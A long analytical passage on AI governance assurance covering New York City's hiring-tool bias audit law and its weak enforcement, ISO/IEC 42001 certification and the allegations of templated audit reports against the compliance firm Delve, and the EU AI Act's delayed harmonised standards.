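The law requires bias calculations only for sex and race or ethnicity, not for age, disability or religion. In 2023, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in the first American settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit limited to the calculations New York requires would not have revealed the problem.

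The auditor also does not have to check whether people with high scores turn out to be good at the job. Software that ranked applicants at random would get nearly perfect impact ratios, given enough applicants. An auditor may add tests, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that nearly every published audit covered only the required groups.

The audit also covers only the tool. An applicant who reads that the software has a ratio of 0.85 for women might prefer a human recruiter, but employers do not have to publish the recruiters' ratio, which could be worse.

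### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

The largest search of employers' websites took place a few months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and assigned them 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking for an audit report and a notice to applicants. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers emailed later.

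| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The true rate among New York employers may well be lower than these figures suggest, because the researchers deliberately added employers already known to have published audits to the list they sampled from. But the students surely missed some documents, because employers put them in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies' results by mid-September 2023, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

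About 95% of the employers had no audit on their websites, but this doesn't show how many were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit may use no hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have had an audit done and withheld the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

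The difficulty comes from the definition, which depends on how an employer uses a tool as well as on what the tool does. Two hospitals could buy identical ranking software. The first bases 60% of each decision on the score, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight and can reasonably say that it doesn't need one. Yet if the second hospital's recruiters rate almost everyone "good", the score will decide nearly every case. Applicants cannot see any of this, and the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's view of whether it needs an audit.

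Researchers can count 14 audits among the 267 employers with jobs in the city, but they can't calculate the compliance rate because they have no way of finding out how many of those employers the law covers. The rate would be 100% if the law covered only 14 employers and 7% if it covered 200.

Wright and colleagues also emailed the employers, with help from Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The law changed that company's practice, but whether it made hiring fairer depends on what replaced the tools.

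Some companies appear to have broken the law. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish it. These clients had a reason to withhold the audit, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that such a suit could cost much more than the city's fines, which they put at up to $547,500 a year. That maximum is higher than the iTutorGroup settlement, so the fines could be substantial. The low chance of being fined weakened the deterrent more than the size of the fines did.

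### The audits that employers did publish

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Eleven auditors produced the reports, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half.

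In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3%, were that low. Much of the difference arises because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3% of all ratios were low and the low ones were scattered at random, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one.

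Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits more applicants had missing details than complete ones. Suppose the software selected 90 of the 200 applicants known to be women, and half of the men. The women's selection rate is 45%, and its ratio to the men's rate is 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 90 out of 250, or 36%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

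About one audit report in six used test data, and in some of these the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. When the scores were random, bias in the vendor's software could not affect the audit's result.

Auditors even calculated the ratios differently. The city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, evidently because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. One auditor awarded passes for various standards even where most applicants' sex or race was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

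Interviews by Groves and colleagues help explain how this happened. Between July 2023 and January 2024 they spoke to 17 people, mainly auditors, who had worked under the law. The auditors' most practical complaint was about access to data. The law puts its duties on the employer, but the vendor usually built the tool and often holds the data. Some vendors refused to hand it over, citing trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements, and one auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive" to get it. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split, because the national population is about half female.

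With so little guidance on choosing data, an auditor could also pick the records that made a client look good. One interviewee said this would be very easy, but added that the firm would never do it.

The auditors disagreed about what independence meant. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some gave advice on reducing bias along with the audit, while others thought an auditor should never advise and so avoided calling themselves auditors. Interviewees reported that some employers had asked another department of their own company to do the audit, which DCWP's guidance rules out. Two interviewees said that wider consulting on responsible AI paid better than the audits, which a client needs only once a year. A firm that sells both therefore has a reason to keep its audit clients happy.

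### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. In one case, the caller was told to complain to the employer.

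State auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the published audits of 32 companies, where DCWP had found only one problem. Timko and Schmidt, whose employer, DCI, sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the auditors who did them, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had mostly not used its own formal procedures or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

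All 32 companies came from Cornell's and the ACLU's lists of published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing, where the most serious breaches are likely to be. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any, and its complaints line didn't work.

Sources disagree about whether DCWP could investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to do so. The Comptroller's review, as Timko and Schmidt describe it, found that the law allowed such investigations but that DCWP rarely made them. DCWP said it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the review's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better, review audits more carefully and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a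 complaint. It also declined to investigate all 17 potential violations that the state auditors had found, so it is unclear how many were real breaches.

In 2026 the department came under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a division for research and analytics. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But it also names pricing and subscriptions among the commissioner's priorities, so hiring audits will have to share the extra staff with that work. A separate city law, New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires research into how automated employment tools affect employees.

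### A template or a warning

The law can also be seen more favourably, as a necessary first attempt. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones possible. The law created a small auditing trade. Auditors developed methods, employers had to ask what their software was doing, and several interviewees said that clients had become more interested in responsible AI generally. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate compliance with the law, and offer lessons to other cities and states. Wright and colleagues criticise the law, but think it is most likely to do good by making employers pause, measure results and consider whether they need the tools at all.

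Legislators can also learn from the law's faults. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes New York State bills that would close the loophole for employers who say that humans play the main part in decisions, and would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by its output, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however the employer claims to use it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file every audit in a standard format with a public body, which would keep old audits available. These fairly modest changes would remove much of the uncertainty about who has complied.

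On an unfavourable reading, the city created demand for a document and got little assurance. In its policy report on the same interviews, the Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of third-party audits that made hiring fairer. The evidence mostly supports this. Forty-four reports from 11 auditors in 16 months is an average of four each, which is little work even if some audits went unpublished. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use. Some of those employers may have stopped using the tools, but outsiders cannot check.

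Both readings can be true, because a law can create a market for audits without making the audits reliable. New York gave employers a reason to buy audits but very little reason to want good ones. An auditor who insisted on complete data and found a ratio of 0.6 would have created a legal problem for the client, who could have met the same requirement by hiring a less careful auditor who used random numbers.

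## Certificates for managing AI: ISO/IEC 42001 and the Delve allegations

New York let almost anyone audit a hiring tool, and nobody checked the auditors. Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 is better designed in that respect, because a certifier can seek accreditation from a national body, which examines its competence and watches its auditors at work. But the certifier judges how a company manages its AI and doesn't test the AI itself.

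ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published the 51-page standard on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it.

### What the standard requires

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. Many companies already have one for quality or information security. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the method as Plan-Do-Check-Act. An organisation works out what it wants and what could go wrong, carries out its plan, checks the results and corrects what failed. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and the vendor of the hospital's ranking software might meet them as follows.

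| Clause | Requirement | What the vendor might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what the management system covers and whose expectations matter | Include the ranking software and leave out an internal chatbot |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt a policy and assign responsibilities | Make a named director answerable for the software |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, and choose measures to deal with them | Record that the software might favour men, and plan a test |
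| 7. Support | Provide people, training and records | Train the engineers who will run the test |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Run the test, and assess the risks again when the model changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit internally and report to management | Have someone outside the team confirm that the test took place |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | Find out why one release skipped the test, and change the procedure |

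An annex adds 38 controls, specific measures such as checking the quality of training data, keeping records of how a system was built, or telling users how to report a problem. One requires the company to define how it will verify and validate an AI system, and by what criteria. A company can leave out some of the 38 and add controls of its own. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has chosen and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. Two certified companies may therefore be using rather different controls.

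### From first review to yearly surveillance

The certification process comes from an older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of every kind of management system. In stage 1, the certifier's auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for a full examination. In stage 2, they look for evidence that staff do what the documents say. For example, if the company's policy requires a manager to approve each new version of the software, the auditors pick several releases and ask to see the approvals.

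When the auditors find that the company has missed a requirement, they record a "nonconformity". The company must correct a major nonconformity before it can get a certificate, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and do a fuller one before the certificate expires.

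Auditors work from samples, so they can miss a lot. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems and has assessed the impact of all but one. An auditor who examines five at random has a one in eight chance of picking that system. Even if four of the 40 lack an assessment, the auditor has only a 43% chance of finding at least one of them. Good auditors choose the riskier systems first, which helps as long as the company has described the risks honestly.

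### What a certificate shows

A certificate supports only the claim that, when the auditors visited, the company had a system for managing AI within a stated scope and what they sampled met the standard. A company can be certified with minor faults if it has promised to fix them. The scope may be one product or one office, so a buyer should check that it includes the software they are considering.

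The certificate doesn't show that a model passed any particular test. Suppose the vendor decides to accept an impact ratio as low as 0.7 when it tests its software for sex bias, and the result is 0.75. A director reviews and approves the result. The software fails the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.8, but the vendor has assessed a risk, applied a criterion and recorded a decision, as the standard requires. An auditor could question the vendor's reasons for choosing 0.7, but the standard doesn't require 0.8.

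The benchmarks in ISO/IEC 42001 apply to the organisation rather than to its AI systems, a distinction that is easy to miss. Manufacturing Chemist (2026), reporting on one certifier's accreditation, told its readers that certification offers assurance that their "AI systems meet internationally recognised governance benchmarks". Danish Standards more carefully contrasts the standard's approach with looking at the details of specific AI applications.

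Defenders of the standard can reply that nobody can test a product properly until the company behind it has repeatable processes. I think this is right. Suppose a laboratory tests the ranking software on Monday and gets a ratio of 0.9, and on Wednesday an engineer swaps in a new model without telling anyone. The result now applies to a version the vendor no longer sells. A vendor that records its releases knows which version the laboratory tested and when to repeat the test. New York's auditors had similar trouble with data, most obviously with the client that had no record of its applicants' sex. A working management system might have exposed that gap long before an auditor had to guess the missing data.

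Still, the reply justifies certification as a first step, and buyers often ask for nothing more. A company can keep excellent records of a test that measures the wrong thing. The hospital should ask for the certificate, the statement of applicability and the test results. If it can get only one, it should probably choose the test results.

### Who checks the certifiers

An auditor who can inspect a factory's quality records may be unable to judge a plan for validating a machine-learning model. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifiers that work on AI (ISO, 2025). AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, which is free for certifiers and accreditors, divides these requirements into competence, impartiality, audit time and process. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new.

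The rules on audit time have a commercial purpose as well as a technical one. A certifier that sends one auditor for two days can easily charge less than one that sends two auditors for a week, and the customer gets the same certificate from either.

Britain's accreditation scheme shows how long it takes to set up checks on certifiers. After the standard appeared, UKAS asked certifiers to say by 31 March 2024 whether they wanted accreditation for it. Eight applied for the first phase. The *Pilot accreditation update* reports that UKAS was then still working out what its own assessors would need to know, and was consulting accreditation bodies in other countries so that their approaches would match. ISO/IEC 42006 did not yet exist, so the pilot began with only the general rules for certifiers.

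UKAS then sent its assessors to watch certifiers audit clients in Britain, the United States, China and India. These witnessed assessments matter because a certifier can write a good manual and still send an auditor who asks weak questions. In 2025 UKAS listed seven certifiers as nearly finished, including Schellman, which Desai heads, and 12 more were applying.

BSI, a British company that sells certification and also publishes British standards, was the first certifier to gain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) carried the announcement on 25 November 2025, 23 months after the standard came out. LRQA and ISOQAR have since gained accreditation too, so UKAS has accredited at least three certifiers. BSI is also accredited by the Dutch and American bodies, and BSI (2026) announced the American accreditation in March.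 UKAS has ended its pilot and now handles new applications routinely. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* links to a list of accredited certifiers but doesn't give the total number of companies they have certified, and that total would still leave out companies with unaccredited certificates.

Companies did not have to wait for any of this to get a certificate, because a certifier can issue one without accreditation. In its announcement, as reproduced in the Association for Advancing Automation's *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers. The warning serves BSI's interests, since it profits if buyers insist on accredited certificates, but the gap of nearly two years was real.

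Accreditation is also limited, because UKAS doesn't recheck each certificate and its assessors can watch only a small share of the audits.

### Software that prepares the evidence

Much of the paperwork that auditors see now comes from compliance-automation software. Like a governance platform, it has task lists and evidence files, but its customers usually just want a report or certificate that will let them close a sale. The software also supplies draft policies and often publishes a "trust page" where buyers can read about the customer's security.

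The software is useful because it collects audit evidence automatically. A company that would once have sent its auditor dozens of screenshots can instead connect its cloud accounts, and the software gathers the same evidence and keeps it up to date. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* says the software makes examinations quicker and more efficient. This praise is probably sincere, because the magazine belongs to the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, whose members compete with some of these sellers for influence over customers.

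The same article, from February 2026, warns about the companies selling such software. There are now dozens, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms, so they cannot sign a SOC 2 report, the accountants' report on a service company's controls. Some have therefore built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and send their customers to them. A director at Schellman told the magazine that any five reports from such a seller would be identical except for the client's logo. Less than two months later, an anonymous writer made much the same claim about one company and published hundreds of documents to support it.

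### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) puts its valuation at $300 million, and Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers. The company advertised support for ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework, but the leaked documents concern information security.

In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an anonymous email alleging that Delve had publicly exposed a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. A few days later, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted to clients that an employee's mistake had exposed the spreadsheet. He said that it linked to draft reports and assured clients that their audits were still valid. By 19 March 2026, a long public accusation had appeared online.

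In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company Delve wrote auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, and that cooperative audit firms then signed them. The writer, who claims to work for a former client, also alleges that Delve's software offered clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place and the same ten risks for every company. The writer says Delve also marked required training as complete for some employees who had done none of it.

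The best-known figure in the case, 493 out of 494, is the number of leaked SOC 2 reports in which DeepDelver found the same stock sentence about scanning devices. The leak contained 575 files, and the other 81 were forms for ISO 27001, the security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* described the 493 reports as "near-identical", which a search for one sentence cannot show. The 494 reports may also represent fewer than 494 clients, because at least one client had several and some drafts were evidently tests, with strings like "sdfsd" in place of a company's name. A shared sentence would be expected if Delve supplied a template, as it says it did.

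The wording of the test results is much better evidence. In a SOC 2 report, the company describes its system and lists its controls, but the auditor has to write the tests and results. DeepDelver reports that these were identical in all 259 of the leaked Type 2 reports, the kind that covers whether controls worked over a period. In every one, the auditor had supposedly been unable to test certain controls because the client had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers. A control on cyber insurance was marked with the note that no cyber incident had occurred, which has nothing to do with whether the client was insured.

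Chance can hardly explain this. If each client had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, which is generous for a young company, the chance that all 259 would do so is about 7%. At 95% each, it is about one in 600,000. If DeepDelver's counts are right, somebody wrote those results without checking the clients. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied a description of its own system.

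The leaked reports were drafts, however, and auditors might have tested the controls and rewritten the text afterwards. DeepDelver says they didn't, having compared one client's draft with its final report and found no change except a digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of the other clients. Investigators could settle this by asking for the auditors' working papers, which ought to record each test.

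The allegations about the audit firms are harder to judge. DeepDelver claims that over six months more than 99% of Delve's clients went to either Accorp or Gradient, and that both operated from India behind American addresses. An office in Delhi or a low price does not prove that an audit was bad. In a Cloud Security Alliance listing, Accorp says that its whole team comes from the four largest accounting firms and that it reviews its work at three levels.

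DeepDelver is anonymous and not a neutral witness. The writer admits that the client company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to the company's customers. People rarely invent such admissions, but someone who makes them also has a reason to blame Delve.

### Delve's reply, and what others have established

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the main accusations. The company says that it provides only software and a draft report, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final version. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve also says that similar wording is normal because companies follow the same standards, that the audit firms supplied the report templates, and that its sample minutes and policies were starting points for customers to edit. In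 a later statement, reproduced by Infinity Compliance, the company compared itself to tax preparation software and said it had "never signed an audit report".

The Tech reports that on 3 April the founders called the accusations a smear campaign based on invented claims and selective screenshots, and described the source as "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". The documents could be genuine even if the writer obtained them by deceit.

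Around the same time, Delve began to concede that something was wrong with some of the auditors in its network, though not that anyone had faked evidence. Its first reply had called the network's auditors established firms that other platforms also used. According to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*, it now said it was removing audit firms "that don't meet our standards", and offered all active customers free repeat audits and security tests. Kaushik wrote that "we grew too fast and fell short of our own standard".

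The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several well-known clients announced they were moving to competitors, and WeMoral reports a class action. Y Combinator's decision does not establish fraud, and the lawsuit's claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

The AICPA has responded to the general problem without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert to the accountants who review other firms' work. In it, the AICPA warns of SOC 2 examinations with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures, and says such work does not meet professional standards.

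That bears on Delve's defence, though it is not a verdict on its auditors. Similar lists of controls are easy to justify, since two companies may well lock their doors in the same way, but identical results are harder to justify because an auditor is supposed to have checked each company's doors. If the final reports matched the drafts, the audits would fall short of the AICPA's standard regardless of who wrote the text.

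### Why a bad report can go unnoticed

Corporate Compliance Insights suggests that Delve may have "industrialized" a problem that already existed. Whether or not the allegations are true, they describe an arrangement in which nobody has much reason to look closely.

A seller that prepares a client's evidence has an interest in that evidence passing. DeepDelver says that a new client could publish a trust page listing security measures as completed before doing any work. Templates save honest companies a great deal of time, but it is easiest to accept them all unread, and the software cannot check whether a board actually met or a manager just clicked "accept".

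The seller may also influence who does the audit. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the anonymous writer accused Delve of routing customers to audit firms that approved everything. Delve replied that customers could choose their own auditors. Both could be true, since most customers in a hurry will take the auditor they are offered. An audit firm that gets most of its clients from one seller could lose much of its business if it fails any of them.

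Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (April 2026) sets out the AICPA's ethics guidance, under which a concentration of referrals may threaten an auditor's independence. Similar concerns apply to deadlines the seller imposes, contracts that let the seller observe the audit, and packages in which the seller sets the audit fee. Under the same guidance, advertising a "100% pass rate" may break the profession's rules. According to DeepDelver, Delve told the writer's company that none of Delve's clients had ever failed an audit.

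Competition on speed and price makes this worse. DeepDelver describes a quotation for SOC 2 that fell from $15,000 to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor. The lower price also included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt to break into the client's systems). A director of one of the certifiers later offered the writer both audits for less than $2,000. At $50 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 40 hours of work on the two audits, even if the firm had no other costs.

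Careful buyers could correct some of this, but many have little reason to be careful. In DeepDelver's experience, quite a few large customers ticked a box without opening the report. Others asked to see the penetration test, which had never taken place, and the company lost several sales as a result. This is one company's account, but it suggests that buyers can learn more by asking a few awkward questions than by reading the report.

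Even a buyer who reads the report may see nothing wrong with it. Companies can't circulate SOC 2 reports freely, so each buyer normally sees one from each supplier, and a copied report looks normal until someone compares it with another. The leak was damaging because it let outsiders make that comparison.

The accountants' own reviewers had a similar difficulty. Firms in the AICPA's programme undergo peer review every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and the institute now says that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where reviewers see signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, they may now compare the reports from several examinations, often about five. If the work is poor, the firm may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its completed audits. The reform is sensible, but a firm that signs a thousand reports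 a year could still issue about three thousand between reviews.

ISO/IEC 42001 is open to the same abuse, because its auditors rely heavily on policies, minutes and risk assessments. A seller could supply a finished AI impact assessment as easily as a set of board minutes. ISO/IEC 17021-1 ought to help, because it bars certifiers from marketing their work together with a consultancy's, or suggesting that certification will be quicker or cheaper for companies that use a particular consultant. Software that writes a company's policies and picks its risks does much of what a consultant does, though sellers will no doubt argue that it isn't consultancy. Accreditation bodies could also borrow the AICPA's method by asking a certifier for ten clients' impact assessments and comparing them. An assessor could do this in an afternoon and would notice if they were all the same.

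## The EU AI Act and its missing technical standards

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company no legal advantage under the EU AI Act. The Act reserves that advantage for companies that follow "harmonised" standards, which the European Commission requests, checks and lists in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. By December 2026 it had listed the first, which is apparently still the only one. The EU had also postponed the duties that the standards were meant to explain.

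### How European product law uses standards

Since 1985, EU legislators have written broad requirements for many products, for example that a toy must not choke a small child, and left technical experts to work out how to test for them. The Commission described the process in its reply to a European Ombudsman investigation. It sends a request to one or more of three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, whose experts draft a standard and agree on it by consensus. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

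Following a standard is voluntary. A company may interpret the law for itself, but it has to defend each of its choices if an authority later doubts its product. According to the explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu, independent guides and legal opinions may come out earlier than the official standards or suit a particular company better, but they give no presumption of compliance.

The missing detail matters a great deal for AI. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's ranking software also sells it in Europe. The Act requires the vendor to look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination, and to correct them. It doesn't say how to measure bias or how much is too much, and leaves the formula to the standards. Unlike New York, which gave employers a formula and let them publish any result, the EU requires the result to be acceptable.

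### The requirements and who checks them

The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, mostly the companies that develop them and sell them under their own name. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and policing. AI is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, and that product needs an outside assessment.

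Under Articles 9 to 15, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation, build in logging, give users proper instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system.

The ranking software is an employment system, so the vendor checks all this itself, under a procedure called internal control. It verifies that its quality system meets Article 17 and examines its technical documentation to see whether the software meets Articles 9 to 15. Then it verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. If all three checks pass, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity and puts a CE mark on the product, with no outside review required beforehand.

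The alternative is a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated and reported to the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation, and later returns to check compliance. Unlike New York's auditors, who had no comparable powers, it can obtain the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing and, as a last resort, demand access to the model.

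| System | Who assesses it | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other Annex III uses, except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
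| AI in machinery | Machinery law applies, and the Commission must add AI requirements to it | By 2 August 2028 |

Sellers of compliance services tend to make outside assessment sound more common than it is. Nemko Digital, part of a certification business, warned that a shortage of notified bodies created a "significant risk of a compliance bottleneck". That warning is fair for makers of medical devices, but vendors of hiring software don't need a notified body. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they listed the types of system for which member states can designate notified bodies. For Annex III, according to the recitals, the list "currently concerns only biometric AI systems". The list has three biometric codes (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition) and eleven for product laws.

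Self-assessment is easier to defend here than in New York, because the Act meets two of Carnahan and Phelps's conditions for self-declaration. Authorities can pull bad products off the market and fine suppliers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of the high-risk rules. But these sanctions deter only if the national authorities are working, and many were late too.

A provider can also decide that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and so avoid the high-risk rules. This resembles the New York loophole but is somewhat better, because the provider must write down its reasoning, show it to an authority on request and register the system in an EU database.

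### Five years of drafting

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, and apply through their national standards bodies. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards by the end of April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management.

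Two weeks before that deadline, the committee's parent bodies admitted that the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). Meanwhile, companies had to prepare from drafts. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how they were coping with the unfinished standards.

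The standard on quality management, EN 18286, came first. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. The listing came nearly three and a half years after the request and ten weeks after 2 August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start.

The Commission caused part of the delay. It sent its request a year before the Act was final, so the experts began work on requirements that were still changing, and the Commission later had to revise the request. Reaching consensus is also slow, and the subject was unfamiliar. There is no settled way to measure a risk to someone's fundamental rights, whereas a committee can agree fairly quickly on how hard to pull a toy's button eyes in a safety test. The committee also could not simply adopt existing standards. Adam Leon Smith,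 in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, describes the quality standard as "home-grown", although related international standards were available.

The way the committee works has also drawn complaints. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies draft these texts. Her office had also asked how inclusive the process was. These concerns are reasonable, because the experts are settling questions about discrimination and policing as well as engineering. Consumers did have some say in EN 18286, since CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, contributed from the beginning. Wider participation would probably improve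 the standards, but it is unlikely to speed up their completion.

### What EN 18286 lets an assessor check

EN 18286 sets out the quality system that Article 17 requires in a form an assessor can examine. Smith explains that "quality" in this standard means compliance rather than customer satisfaction, the usual concern of quality managers. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) lists the contents, which cover a system from conception through testing to operation and include data management, suppliers, changes to the system, serious incidents, consultation on fundamental rights and the estimation of effects on the people concerned.

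As in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, an assessor could compare a few past releases of the ranking software with the vendor's own procedures. If a supplier had replaced the underlying model, the assessor could ask whether the vendor treated this as a change that required new tests. If a client had complained that women were disappearing from its shortlists, the vendor should have a record of deciding whether this was a serious incident to report to the authorities. The assessor could also ask whom the vendor had consulted about applicants' rights, and what it had done with the answers.

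EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, one of the three things a provider verifies under internal control. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it with the words "This standard changes everything", which overstates its effect. A vendor could follow EN 18286 fully and still have no presumption that its data, human oversight or accuracy were adequate. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the assessor could confirm that the vendor had tested for bias, but how much bias is acceptable depends on Articles 9 to 15 and on the standards that are still missing.

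The 2026 amendments let many small and medium-sized providers meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, which the Commission has not yet defined.

### The postponement

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. It moved the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Other parts of the Act still apply, including its bans on certain practices, and the National Law Review warned companies not to treat the amendments as a broad pause.

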